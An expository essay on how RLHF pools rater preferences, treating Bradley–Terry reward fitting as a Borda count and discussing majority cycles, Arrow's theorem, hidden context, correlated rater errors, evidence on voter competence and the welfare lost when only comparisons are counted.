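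Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution. When someone changes her mind because she has learned something, a system can aim at the better-informed preference. But when she has adapted to hardship, become addicted or deliberately taken up a new way of life, neither her old nor her new preference is better informed. A system trained to satisfy current preferences might also change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly objects that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, a system that respects people's agency looks the same as one that shapes what they want.

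Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with standards suited to its role instead of with preferences. For a general-purpose chatbot, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants, and it helps her make an informed choice without trying to run her life. It puts her underlying values ahead of her immediate requests when they conflict, and it refuses to help her harm others. In the mole example, it would tell the woman that she needs to see a doctor, because she values her life more than a quiet evening, but would leave the decision to her.

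Raters would still compare answers under this proposal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works partly this way, and they want the standards to be explicit. The wording of the question asked of raters matters because a woman who would rather hear the comforting answer might still say that a good assistant would give the true one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards. They expect people to agree on rules for a particular kind of system more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Where no actual agreement exists, they would accept rules that people *would* agree to. But hypothetical agreements are as hard to observe as Harsanyi's true preferences, and they leave as much room for the theorist's own values. Real negotiations avoid these problems, but people may bring adaptive or ill-informed preferences to them.

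The ideal of a good assistant also leaves some hard cases open. If the woman's cancer is untreatable and she has said she doesn't want bad news, the assistant has reason both to keep quiet, out of respect for her autonomy, and to tell her, so that she can make informed choices about her last months. If raters were asked what a good assistant would do, they could disagree for the same reasons that philosophers disagree about welfare.

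## The case that the counting rule goes wrong, not the voter

Suppose every rater knows what is good for her, prefers it, and votes for it. The pooled result can still fail to reflect her interests, because reasonable ways of counting the same votes can produce different winners.

### Bradley–Terry fitting as a Borda count

Under Jean-Charles de Borda's rule, voters rank all the candidates, and each candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. A candidate's *Borda score* is the share of possible points it earns. This is also the share of comparisons it wins against rivals drawn at random.

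*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers in the order of their Borda scores. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score, independently of the others.

The proof looks at what happens to the average loss when one answer's score rises slightly. The loss changes in proportion to the answer's predicted win rate minus its actual win rate. At the best fit, a small change in the score no longer affects the loss, so the two rates must be equal:

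average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_z)) = Borda score of A

Here r_A is the answer's score and r_z is a rival's. Every answer is compared against the same set of scores, if we count a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie. The left side rises with r_A, so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the same aggregation problem arises with direct preference optimisation.

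### How a third answer changes the winner

Suppose 51% of raters rank answer A over B over C, and 49% rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 0.745 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 0.245 |

B has the highest Borda score and wins. Yet most raters rank A first, so A beats each rival in a majority vote, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*. If we remove C, A wins with a score of 0.51 to B's 0.49.

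The effect on a trained model can be large. With C in the sample, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.71 above A, as if 67% of raters preferred B. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and the penalty setting β is 0.2, the trained model gives B about 97% of the time, whereas without C in the sample it gives A about 55% of the time.

The rankings alone don't settle which result is better for the raters. Let A be the warm reply to the anxious speaker, B the blunt reply, and C the blunt reply with a spelling mistake. Everyone prefers B to C, and the 49% who do better with bluntness also prefer C to A. The real choice is between warm and blunt, and most raters do better with warm. B wins only because the sample also includes C, a worse version of B.

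Now let C be a refusal to help. The rankings are the same, but they now mean that the warm reply (A) is worse than no help for 49% of raters. The blunt reply (B) is better than no help for everyone, so there is a good case for B. C's place on the ballots is some evidence of how much is at stake for each group, which a vote between A and B alone would not provide.

Halpern and colleagues say that Borda's rule tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over answers with a narrow majority behind them. Critics complain that it rewards blandness. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), it can also give too little weight to a majority that feels strongly.

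Election candidates are fixed before anyone votes, whereas in RLHF a language model usually writes the candidate answers and the developer decides which of them raters will compare. In the example, B overtakes A once C makes up more than 2% of the sampled answers. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and that the number of versions may be a poor indication of what people want.

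A remedy by Procaccia and others gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, so that adding a near-copy of one answer barely changes the scores of the others. But the developer has to choose how to measure closeness, and the small change is guaranteed only if raters split almost evenly between near-identical answers. The guarantee doesn't cover two answers that differ only by a spelling mistake that every rater marks down.

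### Counting majorities instead

A developer who collects several votes on each pair can avoid the Borda count by keeping only the majority's pick. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that fitting scores to those picks ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first whether or not C is in the sample. The choice between keeping every vote and keeping only the majority's pick therefore decides the winner here. The Copeland rule also treats a 51–49 split like a unanimous vote, so it takes no account of the reason for preferring B when C is a refusal.

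Xiao and colleagues also defend the common practice of collecting one vote per pair. If every pair has exactly one vote and one answer wins all its recorded comparisons, that answer gets the highest score. They think this helps explain why RLHF works well despite its theoretical failings.

However, a recorded majority is then one person's opinion. Suppose three raters, drawn at random from the population in the example, each judge a different one of the three pairs. A wins both its comparisons only 26% of the time, B wins both of its own 49% of the time, and each answer wins once in the remaining 25% of cases. The theorem shows that the scores agree with the recorded votes, but those votes may not match what most raters prefer. Combining votes from many similar prompts would reduce this sampling error, but it would also reintroduce the percentages and therefore the Borda count.

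### Majority cycles

Sometimes no answer beats all the others. In an example that Xiao and colleagues use, a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Each rater is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a *majority cycle*, or Condorcet cycle. Whichever answer the developer picks, two thirds of the raters would be better off with the same other answer.

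In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show why no set of scores can fit such votes. A two-thirds majority requires a score difference of about 0.69, so A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score, as it would if every rater were indifferent.

A more capable reward model doesn't remove the problem. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into two kinds. The first arises when the model's internal description of answers is too coarse to tell some of them apart, and the second when the pooled preferences don't fit any single scale. A richer description reduces the first kind but can increase the second, because it exposes preference cycles that a coarser description hid by merging answers. In experiments on artificial data and three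 real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Xiao and colleagues cite a result by Liu and others that even with three raters, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. But a cycle among poor answers does little harm if one good answer beats them all. If the best answers form a cycle, a developer could let the model vary its replies, as a method called Nash learning does.

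### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any voting rule could avoid such problems. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking without cycles. He also required that if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B. The collective order of A and B should depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition he called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails, meets all these conditions.

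Borda's rule violates independence. In the earlier example, suppose the 49% who ranked B over C over A now rank B over A over C. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but A's Borda score rises to 0.755 while B's stays at 0.745, so A wins. Conitzer and colleagues conclude more generally that a rule based on rankings must relax independence to avoid giving one person or a small group the power to dictate or veto results.

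The theorem does not show that pooling raters' choices is hopeless. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, call it naive to conclude from such results that democracy based on direct public input is untenable, since which conditions matter depends on the decision. Independence may not always be desirable, either. Raters' views of C are useful evidence about how bad A is for them when C is a refusal, but a distraction when C is a misspelled copy, and Arrow's condition excludes those views in both cases. The theorem also does not cover how often a rule goes wrong, or methods that use more than rankings.

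### Overruling a unanimous choice

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda count at least gives the preferred answer the higher score. But real reward models cannot score each answer separately, because they calculate scores from features of the answers so that they can score answers nobody has rated. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can make a model rank two answers against the unanimous choice of its raters.

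Their proof uses six answers, each with two features that we can think of as warmth and detail. Answer a has warmth 2 and detail 1, b has 1 and 1, and c has 0 and 0. The other three are near-copies of these. The copy of c, written c′, is, say, 0.01 less warm than c and 0.005 more detailed.

Suppose 60% of raters like warmth but care three times as much about detail, while the other 40% dislike warmth and don't care about detail. The first group ranks a over b over c, and the second ranks c over b over a. Both groups prefer c′ to c, the first because the extra detail outweighs the lost warmth and the second because c′ is less warm.

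The reward model fits one weight for warmth and one for detail. Most of the comparisons are between the a, b and c groups, and they all split 60 to 40. The best fit has a warmth weight of about 0.27 and almost no weight on detail. Because c′ has less warmth than c, it scores lower. The pooled weights reflect the majority's liking for warmth but not the reasons either group of raters had for preferring c′.

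The harm in this example is tiny because c and c′ are nearly the same. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. They also assume fixed features, whereas developers often train a reward model's features too. Halpern and colleagues report a later extension to richer models and note that perfect unanimity is rare in practice. Still, the proof shows that sound votes and complete rankings from every rater don't guarantee even this minimal kind of agreement.

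Ge and colleagues also describe a rule that avoids the failure. It allows only rankings that the features can produce and that never contradict a unanimous preference. Among these, it selects for the first-place answer with the most majority wins, then fills each later place in the same way.

### Differences the reward model cannot see

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The most obvious example is who the rater is.

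They imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. In their example, 80% of the customers have high incomes and prefer answers about something else, while the other 20% need the grant to afford college. All of them vote in their own interests. The reward model learns only from which answers win, and answers about the grant lose 80% of comparisons, so it gives them low scores. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but poorer users may lose information that matters a great deal to them.

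If the reward model had the user's income as an input, it could score information about the grant highly for poorer students and lower for richer ones, so no single answer would have to win for everyone. Without that input, it has to give the information the same score for both groups.

Hidden context can also come from the developer. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset in which some raters had been instructed to judge answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets has no information about which instruction a rater was following, so it learns a fixed compromise between the two that nobody chose.

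Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that something outside the data is dividing the raters. On the combined dataset, the method detected the conflict between the two instructions without labels for them. The researchers then favoured answers that still scored well towards the bottom of their range. This made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers produced by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a system's safety training. A wide range can alert a developer to disagreement hidden by an average, but the developer must still decide whose interests should prevail. In the Pell Grant example, favouring answers with good low-end scores could even hurt poorer students, because answers about the grant score badly with most users.

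### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the aggregation rule deliberately. They give an example in which 23 voters rank three options:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The head-to-head majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B 12–11, B beats C 13–10, and C beats A 15–8. A third rule, ranked pairs, ignores the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, so B wins. Each option wins under one of these well-known rules, so a developer who never chose a rule has still favoured some voters over others.

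Conitzer and colleagues propose adding an explicit aggregation step to RLHF. In one version, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, a published rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the collective ranking. In another version, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer then simulates ratings from a representative sample of the affected population and uses a chosen rule to combine them. For the college chatbot, income could be one characteristic, and the rule could give extra weight to large losses.

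A jury needs several raters per prompt, which multiplies the cost. Simulation is cheaper, but it relies on predictions about people who may never have rated anything, and a representative sample can't help if the model predicts poor students' ratings badly. Both versions still require a value judgment about which rule to use, but the proposal makes that judgment visible so that people can criticise it.

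### Where the comparison with voting breaks down

Dai and Fleisig warn that results about elections don't carry over to RLHF without changes. Social choice theory usually assumes that every voter ranks every candidate and that the aim is to pick one or more winners. In RLHF, each rater sees only a few of the countless possible answers, and the reward model has to score the rest.

Some familiar standards therefore don't apply. For example, it matters little whether a reward model ever produces a tie. Dai and Fleisig restate other standards to cover the wider population and unseen answers. Under their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population prefers one answer to another by more than a set margin, the reward model should also score it higher by more than that margin, even if nobody rated either answer. This test is harder to pass than one that checks only the votes raters cast, and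 a developer with a good counting rule could still fail it if the model generalises badly.

Comparing raters to voters can also make the conflict between them look more severe than it is. A country can have only one president, but a chatbot can give a warm reply to one user and a blunt reply to another. Dai and Fleisig distinguish between preferences that a system can satisfy person by person and judgments that must apply to everyone. They cite the political theorist David Miller's view that the Borda count often works well, while some key moral decisions may call for majority rule. A chatbot can easily personalise the tone of its advice before a presentation, but a rule about helping with dangerous requests affects people other than the user, so developers still need some way to settle disagreements about it.

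## Whether voters' errors cancel out

No counting rule can correct a mistake that most voters make in the same direction. If nearly every rater marks down a correct answer because it sounds cold, the Borda count, the Copeland rule and a simple majority will all rank it too low. Condorcet assumed that voters err independently, and the "miracle of aggregation" requires ill-informed voters to split about evenly. How much we can trust the result of a large vote depends on how closely real voters meet either condition.

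A secret ballot does not make votes independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. For example, a witness who lies convincingly can fool twelve jurors who haven't spoken to each other.

### How many independent voters a crowd is worth

Suppose Ann and Ben are each right 60% of the time, and the correlation between their votes is 0.1. Ben is then right 64% of the time when Ann is right and 54% of the time when she is wrong, and the gap between those two rates is the correlation.

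*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the value of a correlated crowd from how much its vote share varies. Let v be the variance of a single vote, n the number of voters and r the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the total vote is n × v, plus a covariance of r × v for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of voters. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the vote share = v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

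With independent voters the variance would be v/n. The effective number of voters is therefore the number of independent voters whose share would vary by the same amount:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At a correlation of r = 0.1, 101 voters are equivalent to 101/11, or about 9, independent voters. As the number of voters grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/r, so a crowd with this correlation is never equivalent to more than 10 independent voters.

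| Number of voters | Effective number at r = 0.02 | Effective number at r = 0.1 | Effective number at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 101 | 33.7 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,001 | 47.7 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 50 | 10 | 3.3 |

If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the share of correct votes typically differs from 60% by about 5 percentage points. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of 0.1, the typical difference is about 16 points, so the majority is wrong much more often.

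Researchers have found the same ceiling outside politics. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies sources with related errors and calls the upper bounds on their combined precision "remarkably low". *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) arrives at the figure of 10 for a large collection of programs that vote on how to label data.

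### What the correlation leaves out

The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. In an example from *The Phases of Hierarchy*, all the voters copy one common vote on a random fraction of questions and vote independently on the rest. If they copy on a tenth of questions, the correlation is 0.1 and the effective number of 101 voters is about 9. If each voter is right 60% of the time, nine independent voters produce a correct majority 73% of the time, but the 101 voters produce one about 94% of the time, because they vote independently on nine questions in ten.

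For very large crowds, *Odds Law* (2026) identifies what does matter. Suppose that something shared, such as the evidence everybody has seen, sets each voter's accuracy on a given question, and that voters err independently once we hold it fixed. As the crowd grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that the shared factor has pushed individual accuracy below one half. Crowds with the same average accuracy of 60% and the same correlation of 0.1 can therefore perform very differently:

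| How accurate the individual voters are | Accuracy of a very large crowd |
|---|---|
| 52% on about four questions in five, and 90% on the rest | 100% |
| 60% on every question, but on a tenth of questions all copy one vote | 96% |
| 75.5% on half the questions, and 44.5% on the other half | 50% |

A single voter would do better than the crowd in the bottom row. We cannot tell which of these crowds the raters resemble if we know only their average accuracy and how strongly their choices correlate.

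Dependence between voters can also make a majority more accurate. Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1991) extended the jury theorem to correlated voters. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), the version he published in 1992 gives conditions, in terms of average competence and overall dependence, under which a majority is still more accurate than the average voter. By the same account, the 1992 version also shows that negative correlation between groups can improve the majority's accuracy even if some voters know little. For example, if readers of two rival newspapers tend to be wrong about different things, each group's votes can offset the other's mistakes.

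However, Kaniovski (2008) proved that under one pattern of positive correlation between votes, adding jurors can make a jury less accurate until it reaches a certain size, after which adding more makes it more accurate.

### A cue that misleads everyone

Suppose voters are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions. On the other fifth, a misleading cue affects everyone, and they are right only 40% of the time. Their average accuracy is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. Applying Condorcet's theorem to that average, we would expect a large crowd to be right almost always, but these voters tend to go wrong together on the questions with the misleading cue.

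| Number of voters | Majority correct on ordinary questions | Majority correct on misleading questions | Majority correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 79% |
| 31 | 99% | 13% | 82% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% | 80% |

A very large crowd is right on almost every ordinary question and wrong on almost every misleading one, so its overall accuracy settles at 80%. Accuracy peaks at 31 voters. Beyond that, extra voters correct almost no mistakes on ordinary questions, but on misleading ones they still overturn correct answers that a smaller crowd would have reached by luck.

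Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems argues that we can rarely assume both that voters' errors are independent and that voters are competent, meaning that they do better than chance. Independence is plausible if we hold fixed everything that influences all the voters at once, but some of those fixed circumstances will be misleading, and in them voters do worse than chance. If we instead average over all circumstances, voters may well be competent, but their errors are correlated.

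Dietrich and Spiekermann's own theorem requires only that individual accuracy exceed 50% by any given amount at least as often as it falls short of 50% by that amount. Larger groups then do at least as well as smaller ones, but group accuracy levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. The cue example fails even this weaker condition, because individual accuracy is sometimes 40% and never 60%. The peak in group accuracy at 31 voters therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

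The question about the darkened mole could be one of the misleading ones. If fear leads 60% of raters to choose the comforting answer, adding more raters will only give a more precise estimate of that answer's undeserved lead. A developer who tested the same raters on a mix of questions would measure an average accuracy of 64% and might conclude that the remaining errors were noise.

### Comparing informed and uninformed voters

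Testing whether real electorates make shared errors requires a standard for how people ought to have voted. The political scientist Larry Bartels used the choices of similar people who knew more. In *Uninformed votes* (1996), he analysed surveys taken after the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Interviewers in these surveys had rated how well informed each person seemed. Bartels estimated how the link between social characteristics, such as income and religion, and voting changed with information, then calculated how each voter would probably have voted with the highest level of information. This method in effect defines a poor churchgoer's interests as whatever very well-informed poor churchgoers vote for.

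On average, a person's actual probability of voting for a candidate differed from the "fully informed" probability by about 10 percentage points. Pooling votes reduced the error but did not remove it: incumbent presidents did almost 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better. If 100 million voters erred independently, chance would typically move the result by about 0.005 of a point, so even the smaller gap implies that many voters shared an error. Bartels described voters' actual choices as about halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses in *How smart is the American voter?* (2008).

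Critics object that well-informed people may also be more partisan or have different values, and that controlling for income and religion won't remove those differences. Giving an uninformed person the same facts therefore might not make her vote as they do. Researchers who extended the method to turnout also found that extra knowledge mainly brought more people to the polls and strengthened their existing leanings. It changed few people's votes, and those changes largely averaged out.

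Even the direction of the error is uncertain. In an analysis published by LSE (2014), new information moved the attitudes of previously uninformed Americans towards the Democrats by 15% of the scale, because they could better identify the party that shared their policy views. Bartels's results, which concern votes rather than attitudes, would suggest a small move the other way. Informed voters also make mistakes. In a 1988 survey quoted in The American Prospect's *Irrational Voter*, most strong Democrats said that inflation had risen under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. Bartels observes there that such partisan mistakes are often most common among the well informed.

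Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied a similar method to policy opinions. He measured knowledge with factual questions and simulated what Americans would say on more than forty issues if everyone knew as much as the best informed. The simulated opinions often differed from the real ones, partly because knowledge is unevenly spread. Richer people tend to know more about politics, and well-informed people give opinions more often and more consistently, so the overall result leans towards their views. Ignorance therefore biases the result even if each poorly informed person errs at random, much as a well-informed minority can defeat a larger group in Miller's model.

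Althaus assumed that better-informed people understand their interests better. But he did not predict what informed opinion should look like on each issue, and critics complain that any significant gap between the real and simulated publics then counts as an effect of ignorance. His results are better evidence that voters' errors don't cancel out than that the simulated opinions would serve people well.

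### How often people vote correctly

Lau and Redlawsk (1997), in *Voting Correctly*, judged each vote by the voter's own values. Their volunteers followed a mock election campaign on a computer, where headlines scrolled past too fast for anyone to read all the stories behind them. After voting, the volunteers saw fuller information about the candidates, and about 70% said they would still make the same choice. The researchers then built a similar measure from surveys, comparing each person's stated policy views and loyalties with informed judgments of where the candidates stood. By this measure, about 75% of voters chose correctly in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1988.

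Lau and Redlawsk thought that 75% of people voting correctly was a reasonably good result for democracy. Voters can often find the right candidate through shortcuts such as party labels, endorsements and their own finances, without studying policy. But even if 75% vote correctly, the candidate who is better for most voters may win or lose. Suppose candidate A is better for 52% of voters and candidate B for the other 48%. If a quarter of each group votes for the wrong candidate, A gets 51% and wins. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second vote for the wrong candidate, about 75% of people still vote correctly, but A gets 46% and loses.

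Campaigns can produce this kind of imbalance. Bartels cites a major study suggesting that George W. Bush's narrow victory in 2000 depended on having more money for television advertisements in closely fought states in the last weeks. Other researchers applied Lau and Redlawsk's measure to the elections of 2000, 2004 and 2008 and found that lopsided campaigns gave candidates a chance to win votes that would otherwise have gone to their opponents.

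Shortcuts can cause shared errors. In 1976 President Gerald Ford bit into a tamale without removing the corn husk. The political scientist Samuel Popkin thought Mexican American voters could reasonably take this as a sign that Ford didn't know their culture. Bartels replies that nobody knows whether it was a reliable sign that Ford cared less about their concerns than Reagan, his rival for the nomination. If it was unreliable, everyone who used it made the same mistake.

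The main weakness of Lau and Redlawsk's standard is that it takes people's stated preferences as given. Someone who wants a policy only because she misunderstands its effects counts as voting correctly when she picks the candidate who will carry it out. The 75% figure therefore measures how often votes match voters' preferences, and is much weaker evidence about whether they match voters' interests.

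### Economists as the standard

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan looked for mistakes in the beliefs behind people's preferences. He used a 1996 survey in which 1,510 ordinary Americans and 250 economists answered the same questions about the economy. The public was much more inclined than the economists to blame economic problems on foreign aid, immigration and excessive profits. Caplan concluded that people underestimate the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, put too much weight on preserving jobs, and are too pessimistic about the economy. If he is right, these errors add up instead of cancelling out.

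Caplan tested whether economists disagree with the public because they are richer, more secure in their jobs or more conservative. He estimated what members of the public would believe if they had an economist's training but kept their own income, job security and political views. Those other differences explained less than half of the disagreement. His explanation for the rest is that a single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter can hold a comforting false belief without being worse off for it. Raters also have little reason to be careful, since one click among many thousands barely changes a model.

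The political theorist Hélène Landemore questions whether economists' opinions are a sound standard for what is correct. Economists have similar training and could share its blind spots, so their agreement might be another case of correlated error. Even if they are right about a policy's effect on national income, the policy may still be bad for some voters. A worker who expects to lose her job to imports can accept that trade makes the country richer and still have good reason to vote against it. Caplan's evidence that a whole public can lean the wrong way on points of fact is stronger than his evidence that people vote against their interests.

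### Rewarding and punishing governments

Page and Shapiro defended voters partly by arguing that people can judge a government by its results without understanding its policies. In *Democracy for Realists*, Achen and Bartels (2016) argue that voters do this blindly. To avoid defining voters' interests in detail, they look at events that no president could have prevented. A voter learns nothing useful about the president from such an event, and may remove a good leader by punishing him for it.

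In July 1916 sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Achen and Bartels estimate that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote in the state's beach counties by about 3 percentage points that autumn. They also examined droughts and floods across the twentieth century and calculated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. They compare punishing a president for a recession he didn't cause to killing the pharaoh when the Nile fails to flood. Voters also seem to judge the economy by the months just before an election and largely ignore the rest of the term.

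Fowler and Hall (2018) challenged the best-known of these findings in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* Using data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county election results from 1872 to 2012, they found little systematic evidence that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect became smaller and less certain when they made other reasonable statistical choices. They also found that the same methods often produced apparent effects in places and years with no attacks. Achen and Bartels defended their result in a reply, but a single episode in a few counties is too little to establish a general failing in voters.

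The evidence on weather is hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that a government can't prevent a flood but can respond to it well or badly. In *Make It Rain?*, Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied county election results from 1970 to 2006. They found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage but reacted far more strongly to how officials responded. When a president refused a governor's request for disaster aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them. In *Learning about Voter Rationality*, Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018) add that a disaster can reveal how well a government had prepared, so even a rational voter might change her vote after one. The statistician Gelman (2009) took a middle view in a letter to the *Wilson Quarterly*, calling voting a feedback mechanism but a "pretty crude" one.

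Laboratory experiments avoid much of this dispute because researchers can set the participants' interests. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters* (2023) cites work by Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012) as evidence that people systematically misuse shortcuts. Their participants earned money according to how well an "incumbent" performed, and had to decide whether to keep or replace him. The researchers told them to weigh his whole record equally and gave them a financial reason to do so. Participants still gave too much weight to recent results when they knew an election was near, and let the outcome of an unrelated lottery affect their choice. Rhetoric that drew attention to recent performance made the bias toward recent results worse.

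## How much welfare is lost when only comparisons are counted

A rater can know what is good for her and vote for it, and her click will still leave something out. It records which answer she prefers but not how strongly. Take the warm reply to the anxious speaker (A) and the blunt one (B), and suppose that two groups of raters value them as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B |
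|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of raters | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average over all raters | 0.40 | 0.66 |

If every rater picks the reply she values more, A wins 60 to 40. But B has a much higher *average utility*, the mean of how good a reply is for everyone concerned. If everyone gets A instead of B, each rater in the larger group gains 0.1 and each rater in the smaller group loses 0.8.

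### How noisy choices reveal intensity

Real raters waver, and their wavering turns out to be useful. Suppose each rater's chance of picking A follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with β times the difference between her own values in place of the difference in scores. Here β plays the same part as k in the mole example: the higher it is, the more consistently she picks the reply she values more. (Researchers use the same letter for RLHF's penalty setting, but the two numbers are unrelated.)

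At β = 5, a rater in the larger group picks A only 62% of the time, because she barely prefers it. A rater in the smaller group picks B 98% of the time. A's share of all comparisons is therefore:

0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.38

B wins, as it should. At β = 20, raters in the larger group pick A 88% of the time. The other raters were already almost certain to pick B, so their choices barely change, and A wins 53% of comparisons. The winner changes from B to A when β is about 16, so in this example more consistent raters produce a worse result.

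If a rater's chance of picking an answer rose in a straight line with the answer's advantage in value, we could calculate the average difference in value exactly from the pooled percentages. The Bradley–Terry curve is nearly straight for small differences but flattens for large ones. At β = 5, a difference of 0.1 moves a rater's chance of picking an answer 12 percentage points away from 50%, while a difference ten times as large moves it only 49 points.

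Strong preferences therefore count for less than they should. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show that, under simplifying assumptions, standard reward fitting gives the least weight to the raters whose choices are most predictable. In their example, values have no upper limit and β is 1. Seventy per cent of users value the first option 1 point more than the second, and the other 30% value the second M points more. The first option wins at least 51% of comparisons however large M is, so the result stays the same no matter how much the minority loses.

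Whether consistency indicates intensity also depends on why people are inconsistent. When tired raters click at random, their choices don't show how much they care. People may also waver over a choice that matters greatly to them, such as which of two medical treatments to have, but be perfectly consistent about a trivial one, such as whether they like bullet points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the taste for bullet points would count as the stronger preference.

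Even when the formula holds, pooled percentages may not show which answer is better. At β = 20, A would also win 53% of comparisons if every rater valued it about 0.006 more than B. A developer who sees only the 53% can't tell whether A is slightly better for everyone or much worse on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises whenever the relation between values and choices is not a straight line. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone.

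Aouad and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that raters' values are spread symmetrically around the average. They prove that, under this assumption, the answer that wins most comparisons also has the higher average utility. Their method, the sign estimator, fits scores to agree with as many recorded choices as possible, rather than to match the percentage of raters who chose each answer. In tests on simulated people modelled on real users, it disagreed with the population's average preferences 8% of the time, compared with 12% for standard reward fitting. But the values of the raters comparing A and B are not spread symmetrically, because many raters slightly prefer one answer and fewer strongly prefer the other. At β = 20, the sign estimator would also choose A.

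### The loss that no method can avoid

No method can always find the best answer, so researchers measure how bad the outcome can get. They take the ratio of the highest average utility possible with full knowledge of the raters' values to the average utility the method delivers. The method's *distortion* is the largest such ratio over all possible groups of raters. For example, choosing A, with an average utility of 0.40, over B, with 0.66, gives a ratio of 1.65. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half of what was possible.

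Classic work on distortion assumes that voters never waver, and the losses can then be enormous. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, cite proofs that the distortion of any rule that always picks a single winner grows at least with the square of the number of options, and that the Borda count's distortion is infinite. They assume instead that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that values lie between 0 and 1, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons, one from each rater. The smallest distortion that any method can then guarantee is:

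(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is very close to β/2 once β reaches 5, and it doesn't keep growing as the number of answers increases.

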